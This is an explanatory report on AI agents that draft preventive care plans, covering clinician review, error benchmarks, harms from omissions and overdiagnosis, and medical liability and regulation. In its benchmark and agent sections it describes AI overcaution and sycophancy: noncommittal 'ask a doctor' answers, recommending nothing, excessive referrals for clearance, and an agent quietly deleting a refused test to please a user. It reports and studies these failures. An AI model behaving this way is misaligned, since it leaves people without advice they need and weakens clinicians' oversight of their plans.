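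Three minutes may also be optimistic. Reviewing a g-AMIE case took only about 40% less time than a full text consultation. A flawed draft can even slow a doctor down. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes this problem in connection with a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care doctors. A clinic could set a stricter time limit, but the pathology experts' mistakes got larger when they had to hurry.

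A health service could use the same hours better by reviewing only the riskier plans, such as those for users who report an injury. If one user in ten reported an injury, 13,500 hours would allow half an hour for each of their 27,000 plans, long enough to phone the user and ask about it. Under the formula, the reviewer in the table reduces the number of bad plans from 200 to 88 when 20% of plans contain errors, but increases it when only 1% do. However, it is hard to know in advance which plans are risky, and nobody would review the plans of people who forgot to mention an injury.

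### Whether required review gives false reassurance

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that requiring a human reviewer can make matters worse. In his view, people are mostly unable to oversee algorithms as these policies expect. Officials and the public assume that they can, so the requirement leads them to accept faulty algorithms that should have been fixed or rejected. The reviewer may also be blamed for the system's failures.

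A ministry might refuse to release a preventive-care agent that gets 5% of its plans wrong, then approve it once the developer offers to have a doctor sign every plan. If the doctor corrects a third of the bad plans but introduces errors into 1% of the good ones, patients still receive about 43 bad plans per 1,000, only slightly fewer than the 50 that the ministry found unacceptable.

The first step of the argument holds only in a weaker form. Physicians catch some errors, but no study described so far found that they do so reliably. They kept the right answer in 31 of the 48 decisions where CORA contradicted it, and g-AMIE's reviewers consistently corrected invented details. The lack of reliability may be partly due to how institutions organise the work. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes a source as saying that reviewers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases. A health service could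 give them more time if it were willing to pay for it.

The Gallup survey supports the second step. Most American adults were comfortable with AI decisions that a doctor could override, but few wanted AI to decide without a doctor's review. Nobody had told them how often doctors catch AI errors, so their answers can't have depended on that rate. Similarly, when the medical board objected to Doctronic, Utah's officials replied that physicians were reviewing every recommendation, though the state had published only how often those physicians agreed with the AI.

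Still, Green's conclusion also depends on the assumption that governments would have fixed or rejected the faulty system if they couldn't promise a reviewer. They might have released it anyway. Singapore released Health Plan AI without anyone reviewing individual plans. Green also wrote about government algorithms, before language models were widely used. A doctor reviewing a care plan has more training than many of the officials who oversee such algorithms, and can call the patient.

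He asks institutions to produce evidence that human review works before they rely on it, but he does not conclude that they should abandon it. Supporters of prior approval can accept that demand and reply that people can design and measure review like any other part of a health service.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that the design of an AI tool matters. The researchers instructed a custom version of GPT-4 to analyse a case separately from the clinician, then list where the two analyses agreed and disagreed and critique both. The 70 American clinicians in the trial scored 75% with conventional resources alone. Those who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's scored 82%, and those who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%. In an earlier trial with the same cases, access to an ordinary language model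 had not significantly improved physicians' scores.

Clinicians who saw the AI's answer first did significantly better on final diagnoses and next steps than those who formed their own view first, even though the AI had less chance to sway the second group. The difference in overall score could easily be due to chance. One possible reason for the better results is that the AI tended to echo clinicians who answered before it did, which may make it of little use as a second opinion. In a sample of cases, the AI's answer included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, but only 3% of the time when the AI did.

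The trial had no planted errors, so it can't show how well this design helps clinicians catch them. Clinicians who answered first scored higher on final diagnoses and next steps in 52 cases after consulting the AI, and lower in 12. The AI alone scored slightly higher than either group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each case took 10 to 12 minutes. At that pace, reviewing one plan for everyone eligible in Singapore would take roughly 50,000 hours.

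Measuring review costs less than redesigning it. A health service could estimate d by slipping drafts with known faults into reviewers' queues, counting how many faults they correct, and removing the drafts before patients see them. Some of the faults should be omissions, like the missing statin, because a test made up of misspelt drugs and squat jumps would overstate d. Independent clinicians could estimate f by comparing drafts with the reviewed versions without knowing which was which. Utah could run the planted-fault test with Doctronic now. If the reviewing physicians caught 30 of 50 planted faults, the state could be reasonably confident that they catch between 46% and 72% of such errors, an estimate it can't get from the 91% agreement rate.

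## How a preventive care plan can cause harm

If a reviewer misses an error in a care plan, a healthy man might just take walks that are too short for a month, or he might have a cancer that nobody looks for. People who would let an agent fill in the details tend to have minor errors in mind, while people who want a clinician to approve every plan worry about serious ones.

A preventive care plan can harm someone by what it recommends, such as squat jumps for a bad knee (an error of commission), or by leaving out something they need, such as a statin (an error of omission).

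### Advice that does harm

Hard exercise can endanger someone with an undiagnosed heart condition, but an agent can also recommend hard exercise to someone whose condition it has been told about. Akrimi, Schwensfeier and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT for 12-week plans for three fictional patients in *ChatGPT-4o-Generated Exercise Plans for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus*. One was a 65-year-old man with proliferative retinopathy, in which fragile new blood vessels grow in the eye. The prompt included this diagnosis, but ChatGPT still recommended high-intensity training, which can cause those vessels to bleed or the retina to detach.

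A diet can also do harm, even when every food in it is healthy for most people. Suppose the 52-year-old man takes lisinopril for his blood pressure and has early kidney disease. An agent trying to lower his blood pressure further might suggest beans, bananas, spinach and a salt substitute. Many salt substitutes contain potassium. Lisinopril and kidney disease both make it harder for his body to get rid of potassium, and too much can cause a dangerous heart rhythm. A reviewer would need his list of medicines and a recent kidney test to see the problem.

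Screening can harm people through overdiagnosis, which means finding a disease that would never have caused symptoms or shortened the person's life. In an example with invented numbers, doctors offer 1,000 healthy people a test for a slow-growing cancer that would kill 8 of them without screening.

| Result of screening 1,000 people | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Positive test | 100 |
| False alarm, after further tests | 60 |
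| Cancer found and treated | 40 |
| Cancer that would never have caused trouble | 15 of the 40 |
| Death prevented | 2 of the 40 |
| Death from the cancer despite treatment | 6 of the 40 |

The other 17 would have survived whether doctors found the cancer early or waited for symptoms. If treatment causes lasting side effects in one patient in five, 3 of the 15 people with harmless cancers will live with side effects from a treatment they never needed. Nobody can tell who those 15 are, and each of them may believe the test saved their life. An agent that recommended the test could therefore receive grateful feedback from people it harmed.

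The balance also depends on who takes the test. In a group with half the risk of dying from the cancer, screening might prevent 1 death instead of 2 but cause about as many false alarms. An agent that recommends the test too widely will do more harm than good among the extra people tested, even if the test is worthwhile for people at high risk.

### Advice that is missing

At 52, the man is also due for bowel cancer screening. If the agent leaves it out of his plan, a growth that a doctor would have found and removed could become cancer. This could happen even if the rest of the plan is excellent and he feels better for following it.

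A plan with a gap can be worse than no plan if it makes a patient stop seeking care elsewhere. Suppose the agent tells a patient that his preventive care is up to date. When he later notices blood in his stool, he may put it down to haemorrhoids and wait six months before he sees a doctor. A normal screening result can give the same false reassurance, since every test misses some disease.

An agent could make the reviewer's job easier by listing every service that people of the man's age, sex and history might need, with a decision and a reason for each. If the statin entry compared his 6% risk from the new equations with the old 10% threshold, she could at least see the mistake. The list would still omit anything that isn't in his record.

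### How often AI advice goes wrong

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed count of severe errors. It uses 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions across the cases, and an error counted as severe only if all three physicians who rated that action agreed. Language models then compared each AI system's advice with these ratings.

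Across 20 language models and four clinical AI tools, the advice had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. The clinical tools, which search medical sources before they answer, had the lowest error rates.

The grading was strict, and often counted an action as missing if the AI implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a specialist answering a colleague might not think to mention. But these make up much of preventive care, so leaving them out is harder to excuse in a preventive agent.

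*IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures omissions in medical advice, found a similar pattern. The six models it tested had mean omission scores from 0.79 to 2.28, where higher is worse, and four of them scored below 0.5 for harmful recommendations. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 0.09 for harmful recommendations and 1.13 for omissions. Training a model to avoid dangerous statements may make it leave out useful ones, though the scores alone don't prove that. Anthropic's Opus had the lowest omission score, but Opus also did the scoring, which may have biased the result.

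Neither benchmark focuses on prevention. *Benchmarking large language models for personalized, biomarker-based health intervention recommendations* (Jarchow, Bobrowski and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. The researchers wrote profiles of 25 fictional people who wanted to live longer by fasting, eating less, exercising or taking supplements or drugs, then varied the wording and instructions to create 1,000 test cases. Seven models answered each case four times with extracts from research papers and four times without, producing 56,000 responses. GPT-4o mini judged each response against notes that doctors had checked.

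Without the extracts, GPT-4o scored 0.99 out of 1 for safety and 0.85 for comprehensiveness. The gap was wider for the weaker models. GPT-4o mini scored 0.97 and 0.45, and the small model Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.89 and 0.28. The extracts lowered GPT-4o's comprehensiveness to 0.76, perhaps because they included irrelevant passages.

A model can score high on safety and still fail by being too cautious. Jarchow and colleagues note that such a model may recommend nothing, not even exercise. Most of the models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may give fuller answers.

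### Whether models follow screening guidelines

Newer models follow preventive guidelines more closely than older ones. In *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models' Responses to Preventive Care Queries*, Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026) tested 35 models on all 142 recommendations that the US Preventive Services Task Force had published by May 2025. Each question came from a simulated user the recommendation applied to, such as a 70-year-old man who had smoked and wanted to know about screening for a swollen artery in the abdomen. GPT-4.1 mini scored each answer twice, and the main results include only answers that received the same score both times.

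The best model in 2025 matched the Task Force in 66.9% of cases, and the best in 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, matched it in 87.8%. The next table shows the average for all models.

| Task Force's position | Matched in 2025 | Matched in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends, with high certainty of a substantial benefit | 84.8% | 93.3% |
| Recommends, with a moderate benefit or less certainty | 72.9% | 83.9% |
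| Offer selectively, depending on the patient | 91.8% | 94.9% |
| Recommends against | 61.7% | 82.7% |
| Too little evidence to decide | 28.3% | 40.7% |

The 2026 test covered only ten models, most of them chosen because they were their developers' strongest, so these averages are weak evidence of how the cheaper models that a health service might use would perform.

Most mismatches arose because the models avoided a definite answer. Advice to ask a doctor is harmless to someone who will do so, but it leaves someone without a doctor with no recommendation. A noncommittal answer might also encourage someone to get a test they already want when the Task Force recommends against it. Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning raised the best model's score to 96.0%, so developers can fix some of these mismatches without a new model.

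Results for cancer advice vary more. The review *Large language model integrations in cancer decision-making* covers nine studies of screening and prevention. Eight reported accuracy or appropriateness between 64% and 95%, and the ninth gave an overall quality rating of 45%.

### Experts disagree about exercise plans

Studies of AI exercise plans give no single error rate. *The AI recommendation paradox* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies and identified safety flaws in the plans from 14 of them. One dangerous plan was enough for a study to be counted, so the resulting 58% is not the share of plans that were unsafe. The review also counted advice as unsafe if it left out the health check that some people need before they start exercising.

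The most common safety problem in the nine diabetes plans that Akrimi and colleagues examined was that they didn't tell users to see a doctor first. Zaleski and colleagues, in a study that He and colleagues include, found the opposite problem when they compared ChatGPT's advice with exercise guidelines, as 53% of the inaccuracies came from telling people too readily to get medical clearance. A rule that sends every user to a doctor first would fix the first problem but worsen the second.

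Experts also disagree about what counts as safe. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions for At-Risk Populations*, had Google's Gemini 2.5 write 45 plans for three complicated fictional cases, including a person with a worn knee and a risk of falling. Average safety scores from three exercise specialists ranged from about 3.7 to 4.1 out of 5, depending on how detailed the prompt was. But the specialists barely agreed in their overall scores, which had a reliability of 0.139, where 1 would be perfect. One specialist consistently gave lower marks than the other two. If a health service relied on a single reviewer, the error rate it measured could depend heavily on who that reviewer was.

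*Evaluation of AI-generated exercise prescriptions for diverse cardiac conditions in rehabilitation* reports a favourable average safety score of 5.0 for 30-day programmes that a DeepSeek model wrote for five simulated heart patients. The reviewers found nothing clearly unsafe. Five programmes are too few to show that such a model is safe for heart patients in general, but they show that dangerous advice isn't inevitable, even for people at high risk.

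### Failures that agents add

Most of these studies tested a single answer to a complete description of a patient. An agent has to gather the facts itself, and some of them will be missing. Suppose the man had a kidney test at a hospital whose records the agent can't read. If the agent treats the missing result as normal, it will judge the potassium-rich diet safe. Jarchow and colleagues gave their models more information than a typical user would supply, so the high safety scores don't show how the models perform when facts are missing. A developer can reduce the danger by making the agent record missing facts as "unknown" and blocking any advice that depends on them.

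An agent also builds each step on the last. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, warn that a minor early error can cascade into serious consequences. If the agent wrongly records the man as a non-smoker, it will underestimate his risk of heart attack and leave out the statin and the advice on quitting. If it saves "low risk" to its memory, next year's plan may start from the same mistake. Each later step can be correct given what came before, which makes the original error harder to find.

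Small error rates add up over several steps. If an agent gets each of five steps right 98% of the time, and errors at different steps are independent, it gets all five right in about 90% of plans (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90). Roughly one plan in ten would then contain at least one error, although a good check at the end could catch some of these errors.

An agent that tries to please the user may also weaken the plan over repeated revisions by removing the parts he dislikes. Suppose the man finds the stool test for bowel cancer unpleasant and asks for a plan without it. He is entitled to refuse, but if the agent deletes the test, neither he nor his doctor will see later that he is missing it. The agent may also reduce his exercise gradually. If he complains that his walks are dull and the agent cuts the weekly total by 10% each time, 120 minutes becomes about 71 after five complaints. The agent should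 keep a refused test on the plan, marked as refused, and tell the doctor when the exercise falls well below the goal she set.

Finally, a developer may update the model after testing, which may change its performance. In Johnson and Gaissmaier's tests, two versions of GPT-4 dated three months apart matched the Task Force in 47.0% and 57.0% of cases, though some of that gap could be chance. They tested the same version of GPT-4.1 in both years, and it scored 59.4% and then 60.4%.

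An update that improves the average can still introduce new errors. A 10-point rise could mean that the new version corrects 20 answers in 100 but gets 10 wrong that used to be right. *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, a comparison of AI advice on treatment, ran all its tests between 29 August and 14 September 2025 to limit the effect of updates. A health service uses an agent for much longer, so it would have to keep the version fixed to get the same protection.

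### People who get worse plans

Errors affect some groups more than others. In Johnson and Gaissmaier's test, answers about children matched the Task Force in only 22% of cases in 2025 and 36% in 2026. This may be partly because the Task Force finds too little evidence on many children's topics, and models handle such topics badly for patients of any age. A parent who asked about a child would still be more likely to get an answer that departs from the guidelines.

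In the longevity benchmark, GPT-4o scored 0.78 on profiles of people over 60, 0.67 on those aged 20 to 39 and 0.63 on those in between. The older profiles mostly involved common heart, bone and muscle diseases, while several of the younger ones contained signs of rarer hormonal disorders that needed attention before any diet or exercise plan. The difference in scores may therefore come from the diseases rather than from age. The lower scores for younger people are still worrying for prevention, because someone who feels well but has an undiagnosed hormonal disorder could pass an agent's eligibility checks.

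Women may also get less from some plans. In a trial of 87 untrained students that He and colleagues review, Masagca compared an exercise programme written by ChatGPT with one written by a person. Women on the ChatGPT programme showed no significant improvement in fitness, whereas women on the other programme improved. One trial with an old model can't show that AI plans generally fail women, but an average across both sexes would have partly hidden this result.

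A plan can also be too hard for some users to read. Zaleski and colleagues found that ChatGPT's exercise advice required a college reading level. A safety warning gives little protection to a user who can't understand it, even though a clinician reviewing the plan would count it as present.

### What ordinary care leaves out

An agent's errors matter less if people would otherwise get worse care, or none. Wu and colleagues found that when the doctor did nothing, there was potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Even the worst AI system reduced that rate by about a third, and the best by about 92%.

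The comparison with doing nothing makes AI look better than it should when the patient is healthy. In Wu and colleagues' cases, doctors had already decided that the patients needed a specialist's opinion, so doing nothing was bound to look bad. Another year without a plan would probably not harm the 52-year-old man, but among thousands of people like him, some would have a cancer or heart attack that they could have avoided.

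Doctors also omit a lot. In the g-AMIE test, the clinicians' own plans covered only about a third of the recommended next steps. One doctor working alone can't fit all the recommended preventive care into a day, and Johnson and Gaissmaier cite survey evidence that doctors short of time choose which preventive guidelines to mention. Patients miss care too. In 2025, about a third of those due for a Healthier SG check-in missed it.

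Doctors make errors of commission too. Tung, Le and colleagues (2025) note in *Performance of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language Models in Guideline-Concordant Prostate-Specific Antigen Testing* that doctors often order PSA blood tests for prostate cancer when guidelines don't support them. An agent that followed the guidelines could spare some men the false alarms and needless treatment that follow.

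Giving doctors access to AI doesn't guarantee that their plans will include everything they should. Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 generalist physicians wrote plans for some of the same cases. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their plans, but physicians with AI help still scored below the leading models working alone. They often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. Had they included all of its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they actually wrote and GPT-5.4's, because the physicians and the model each caught things the other missed.

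How much harm an omission does depends on whether the agent replaces a doctor's advice or adds to it. Suppose 1,000 people are due for bowel screening, and their doctors would remind 600 of them while an agent would remind 800. If the agent's reminders replace the doctors', 200 people get no reminder, including some whom their doctor would have reminded. If the clinic keeps both, and doctors and the agent miss people independently, only 80 get no reminder. In practice the number would probably be higher, since doctors and agents often work from the same incomplete records.

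## Who is responsible when a plan causes harm?

Suppose a hospital scan finds that an inactive man of 58 has a thickened heart muscle, which can make hard exercise dangerous. The hospital writes to his clinic, but the letter never reaches his record there, and he assumes that his doctor knows. A year later the clinic's AI agent reads the record and asks him about injuries, but not about his heart. It drafts an exercise plan with two sprint sessions a week, which his doctor approves in 40 seconds. In the second week he collapses during a sprint and survives with lasting brain damage.

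The doctor is accountable for the plan because she approved it and owes the patient an explanation. Moral responsibility is about who deserves blame, which depends on what each person knew, could have found out and could control. A clerk who lost a letter about the patient's care might deserve more blame than the doctor. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm, and the money often comes from an insurer that did nothing wrong.

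### The claim against the doctor

To win a negligence case, the man generally has to show that someone owed him a duty of care, breached it and caused him damage as a result. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same steps in the United States and Germany. The details below come from England and Wales.

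A duty of care is easy to show, because she is his doctor and approved a plan written for him. According to Browne Jacobson's *Damned if they do, damned if they don't*, courts judge breach by the Bolam test, under which a doctor meets the standard of care if a responsible group of her peers would have done the same. Her 40-second approval will look bad, but speed alone is not a breach. Many doctors might approve four brisk walks a week that quickly, but fewer would approve sprints for an inactive man of 58 without asking about chest pain, fainting or past heart tests.

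Causation is harder to show. The record did not mention the patient's heart, so the doctor would have learned no more by reading it for ten minutes than she did in 40 seconds. If her only fault was reading too fast, she can argue that careful reading would not have prevented the harm. The patient has a better claim if a careful doctor would have asked about his heart, because he would then have mentioned the scan.

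The brain damage is clearly damage in the legal sense. If he had found the sprints tiring and given up in the first week, her approval would have been just as careless, but he would have had nothing to claim for.

### The clinic and the developer

If the clinic employs the doctor, it is also liable for her negligence, even if it did nothing wrong itself (vicarious liability). Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that a court still has to find the doctor at fault first.

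The man can also claim that the clinic itself was negligent, perhaps because it lost the letter or did not train the clinician to use the agent. Approving each plan in 40 seconds means approving 90 an hour. If the clinic expected that pace, it left her no time to ask patients questions. To prove causation, the man needs to point to the question she did not ask.

A negligence claim against the developer is harder, because the patient would have to show that the developer's careless choice led, through the doctor's decision, to his collapse. He could instead bring a product liability claim, which would require him to prove that the product was defective and that the defect injured him, but not that anyone was careless. Proving a defect in an opaque AI system can require expensive expert work. This case is simpler than most, because anyone who tries the agent can see that it never asks about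 heart disease.

The Consumer Protection Act 1987, which governs claims over defective products in England and Wales, predates modern software. According to Lawton and colleagues, software supplied without hardware appears not to count as a product under the Act. Courts also judge a product as it was when supplied, so the Act may not cover a fault introduced by a later update. They conclude that clinicians and their employers remain the most attractive parties to sue.

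The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers faults caused by the manufacturer's updates. A court can presume a defect if one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

### If no clinician saw the plan

Now suppose the man got the same plan from an app that works within limits set in advance, as Singapore's does. That removes the person he could most easily have sued. His doctor may have agreed with him on a goal to exercise more, but if she consulted him properly and had no reason to suspect heart disease, she probably did nothing wrong.

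His claim would instead be against the people who designed the app and chose its limits. He could argue that they should not have let the app assign sprints to an inactive man of 58, or should have asked about his heart. This may take more expert evidence than a claim against one doctor. But a faulty rule affects everyone it covers, so several injured users could share the cost of proving the fault.

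His own answers would also matter more. If the app asked whether a doctor had ever found a problem with his heart and he ticked "no", the defendants could argue that he was partly to blame, and a court might reduce his compensation.

*Ethical and practical challenges of generative AI in healthcare and proposed solutions* describes one proposal by Abràmoff and colleagues for dividing the blame. The developer would be at fault if the provider had used the software properly, but the clinician would be at fault if she had used it only as an aid. Under this rule, the developer would be responsible for the app's plan and the doctor for the plan she approved, even though both plans contain the same mistake. A developer could reduce its risk by selling its agent as a doctor's assistant.

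### Whether clinicians become a liability sink

Lawton and colleagues fear that clinicians will become a "liability sink", taking on liability for AI systems they can neither fully understand nor control, much as a heat sink draws heat away from the rest of a machine. They compare the clinician to a driver using Tesla's Autopilot. In many collisions, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact, too late for the driver to do anything, yet in Britain the driver would probably still be liable.

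The argument assumes that clinicians will bear most of the legal liability. Fotheringham and Smith (2024), in *Accidental injustice*, think courts in England and Wales are likely to hold clinicians solely negligent for harm caused by software defects. Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* disagreed about who would be liable, but one psychiatrist thought that "ultimately, it's still going to be the doctor". Few real cases have tested these predictions. Even if a clinician is the easiest person to sue, the claim may fail, as the man's trouble with causation shows.

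The liability sink argument also depends on the clinician having too little understanding and control to deserve the liability. This is only partly true of the doctor who approved the plan in 40 seconds. She cannot inspect the agent's training data, and she might have no way to know if the agent worked less well for patients of some ethnic backgrounds. But she can read the plan, and she can question whether an inactive 58-year-old man should be sprinting without understanding how a language model works. Doctors already use automated readings of heart tracings without seeing how the machine produced them. The argument is therefore much stronger for faults hidden inside an agent than for faults visible in its plans.

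The doctor may have less control over her workload than over any single plan. If the clinic gives her 90 plans an hour, she can question only a few. The unfairness of holding her responsible then comes from the clinic's staffing as much as from the AI, and it would remain even if she understood the agent perfectly.

### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

With so few real cases, researchers have turned to mock jurors. Tacconelli and colleagues wrote a story about a woman with ovarian cancer whose condition worsened after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and her doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. The analysis covered 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians, each of whom read one version. The researchers included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical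 experts.

Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table shows the average ratings.

| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | American adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
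| Nonstandard | Nonstandard, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Standard, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The AI's agreement raised the Americans' rating by about 0.4 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. All three groups thought it more reasonable to accept advice to give the standard dose than to reject it. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, accepting and rejecting the advice scored about the same.

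These results are evidence against the fear that following AI makes a doctor look worse. They do not refute the liability sink argument, because participants judged only the doctor and could not blame the hospital or the developer. An AI's agreement could make a doctor look more reasonable and still leave her as the only person the patient can easily sue. The experiment also tested only one cancer case, and jurors might be less forgiving when a healthy person is hurt.

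A clinician's mistake looks worse if they disagreed with an AI that was right. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes a 2025 experiment in which 1,334 participants judged radiologists who had missed something on a scan. AZmed, which sells AI for radiology, reports that for a missed brain bleed, 72.9% of judgments went against the radiologist when the AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 50.0% when the AI had missed it too. The first figure fell to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false alarms.

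A doctor worried about lawsuits could conclude that agreeing with the agent is safer. If she deletes its recommendation and the patient comes to harm, his lawyer can show that the agent was right and she overruled it. If she leaves in a bad recommendation, she can at least say that the agent had recommended it. Liability could therefore make automation bias worse. Telling jurors how often the agent is wrong might reduce this pressure.

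The way a doctor uses AI affects how jurors see her. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, mock jurors considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. They sided with the patient more often when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result, than when she had read it alone first and then again with the AI, though the mistake and the injury were the same. The study's lead author told AJMC (2026) that reading twice takes longer but is likely to reduce liability.

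The man's doctor might have gained similar protection if she had written down her own exercise recommendation before opening the draft. But none of these experiments varied how long the doctor took, so they cannot show how jurors would react to a logged time of 40 seconds.

### Insurance, contracts and the power to refuse

Insurance answers part of the liability sink argument, because good cover protects a doctor from financial ruin, but she still has to go through the investigation and the distress. Lawton and colleagues warn that clinicians involved in such incidents can develop depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress, and that learning from a mistake is harder when nobody understands how the AI made it.

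Smith and Fotheringham have proposed that clinicians and developers pay into a common insurance pool, which would cover harm involving AI. An injured patient might then receive money without a long dispute over fault. Charging developers more if their agents hurt more people would also give them a reason to fix those agents. Research gives little indication of what doctors would accept. The review *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* found no consensus on who should be liable, though some studies reported support for sharing liability between physicians and manufacturers.

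In England and Wales, a doctor who has to compensate a patient can already ask a court to make the developer contribute. She must show that the developer is liable too, which again raises the difficulties with product liability, and the developer may have excluded such claims in its contract. The clinic usually negotiates that contract, so it is better placed than the doctor to fix this. It could refuse to buy an agent unless the developer agrees to pay for harm caused by the agent's faults. A national health service could insist on this more easily than a small clinic could.

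A clinician can also refuse to approve a plan, or refuse to use the agent at all. Lawton and colleagues expect many clinicians to switch such systems off rather than accept the risk. But refusing is practical only if the clinician has time to do the work another way. If the clinic has filled her day with approvals, each refusal creates an appointment she has no room for.

Alternatively, instead of recommending a plan, the agent could show her the likely effects of several options and the facts it lacks, and she and the man could then choose together. Lawton and colleagues think clinicians would be more comfortable accepting liability for decisions they understand and control. The conversation would probably have revealed the scan, but it would also take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

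### Wellness product, decision support or medical device

In the United States, the FDA's requirements for an agent depend largely on its intended use and on who receives its advice. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) covers low-risk products that encourage a healthy lifestyle. A developer can claim, for example, that its product promotes physical activity, which may help reduce the risk of high blood pressure as part of a healthy lifestyle. The FDA does not intend to check whether such products meet the requirements for medical devices, and it warns that this policy does not mean the products are safe or effective.

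An app that writes exercise plans for healthy people would probably qualify as a wellness product, even if some of its plans included sprints. The FDA's examples of products that are not low-risk include implants, lasers and tanning lamps, but no products whose risk comes from bad advice. An app loses its wellness status if it guides treatment or tells users to take a specific clinical action.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) deals with advice to health professionals. Software of this kind is not a medical device if it meets all four of these conditions:

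- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It works from medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
- It supports a professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgement.
- It lets her review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA also does not intend to enforce its device requirements for software that offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The agency issued the January revisions of both documents without seeking public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size.

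Small changes can therefore move an agent from one category to another.

| What the agent does | Probable status |
|---|---|
| Sends a healthy user an exercise plan to improve fitness | Wellness product |
| Gives a doctor a list of cholesterol drugs to consider, with the reasons | Decision support, not a device |
| Tells a patient which cholesterol drug to take | Medical device |
| Looks for an abnormal rhythm in a heart tracing | Medical device |

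The condition about reviewing the basis for a recommendation depends on whether the developer intends the software to make that review possible, not on whether doctors do it. An agent could display all its sources and be exempt from the device rules even if busy doctors approved its plans in 40 seconds. The exemption therefore depends on the kind of human review that Green thinks governments should test before they rely on it.

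The FDA does recommend that such software point out missing or unexpected data. If the draft had included a warning that the software found no heart tests or hospital letters, the man's doctor would have had a reason to ask him about them, and a weaker defence if she hadn't.

The FDA may treat newer systems differently. In an August 2026 discussion paper, it proposed judging the risk of generative AI by how independently the system acts and how serious a wrong output could be. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA also considers whether advice to patients is inherently riskier than advice to professionals. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards, including clinicians' review of samples. The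 discussion paper is not guidance and does not yet change any requirements.

None of this determines who would compensate the man. An American court would still have to consider negligence or product liability, whatever the agent's category.

### What the EU and Singapore expect of clinics

The EU's AI Act gives duties to both developers and deployers, the organisations that use an AI system. Under Article 14, the developer of a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Under Article 26, a clinic that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. The clinic must also monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

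The Act does not generally require a clinician to approve every output. But a clinic that left its doctor 40 seconds for each plan would struggle to show that it had supported her properly. The clinic's own duty to make oversight workable partly answers the liability sink argument.

These duties apply only if the agent counts as high-risk. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device needs an independent body's assessment before sale. The Act also lists some health uses as high-risk, such as triaging emergency patients. EU law does not treat lifestyle and wellbeing software as a medical device, so an app that only writes exercise plans for healthy people might avoid these duties.

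The EU has postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, a patient hurt by a medical agent would have to rely mainly on existing device rules, product liability and national negligence law.

Singapore relies more on guidance. Its Ministry of Health, its Health Sciences Authority and the agency now called Synapxe first published the *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Guidelines* in 2021. The guidelines recommend good practice to developers and to organisations that deploy AI, and they complement the Authority's binding rules for medical devices. Singapore's general *Model AI Governance Framework* advises organisations to choose the level of human involvement by weighing the likelihood and severity of harm.

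Health Plan AI fits that approach because it gives exercise plans to healthy people without a doctor's review and excludes people with chronic conditions. But good-practice guidance does not settle who would pay if a user collapsed. Synapxe helped write the guidelines and now monitors the tool's safety, so an independent body should investigate any serious injury.

### The records an investigator would need

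Whatever the law, the man cannot show who was at fault unless someone has kept the evidence.

| Record | What it could show in his case |
|---|---|
| Version of the model and its safety rules | Whether an update introduced the fault, and who else used that version |
| What the agent read and asked | Whether the hospital letter was missing, and whether the agent asked about his heart |
| The draft and any warnings with it | Whether the agent chose the sprints and pointed out the missing tests |
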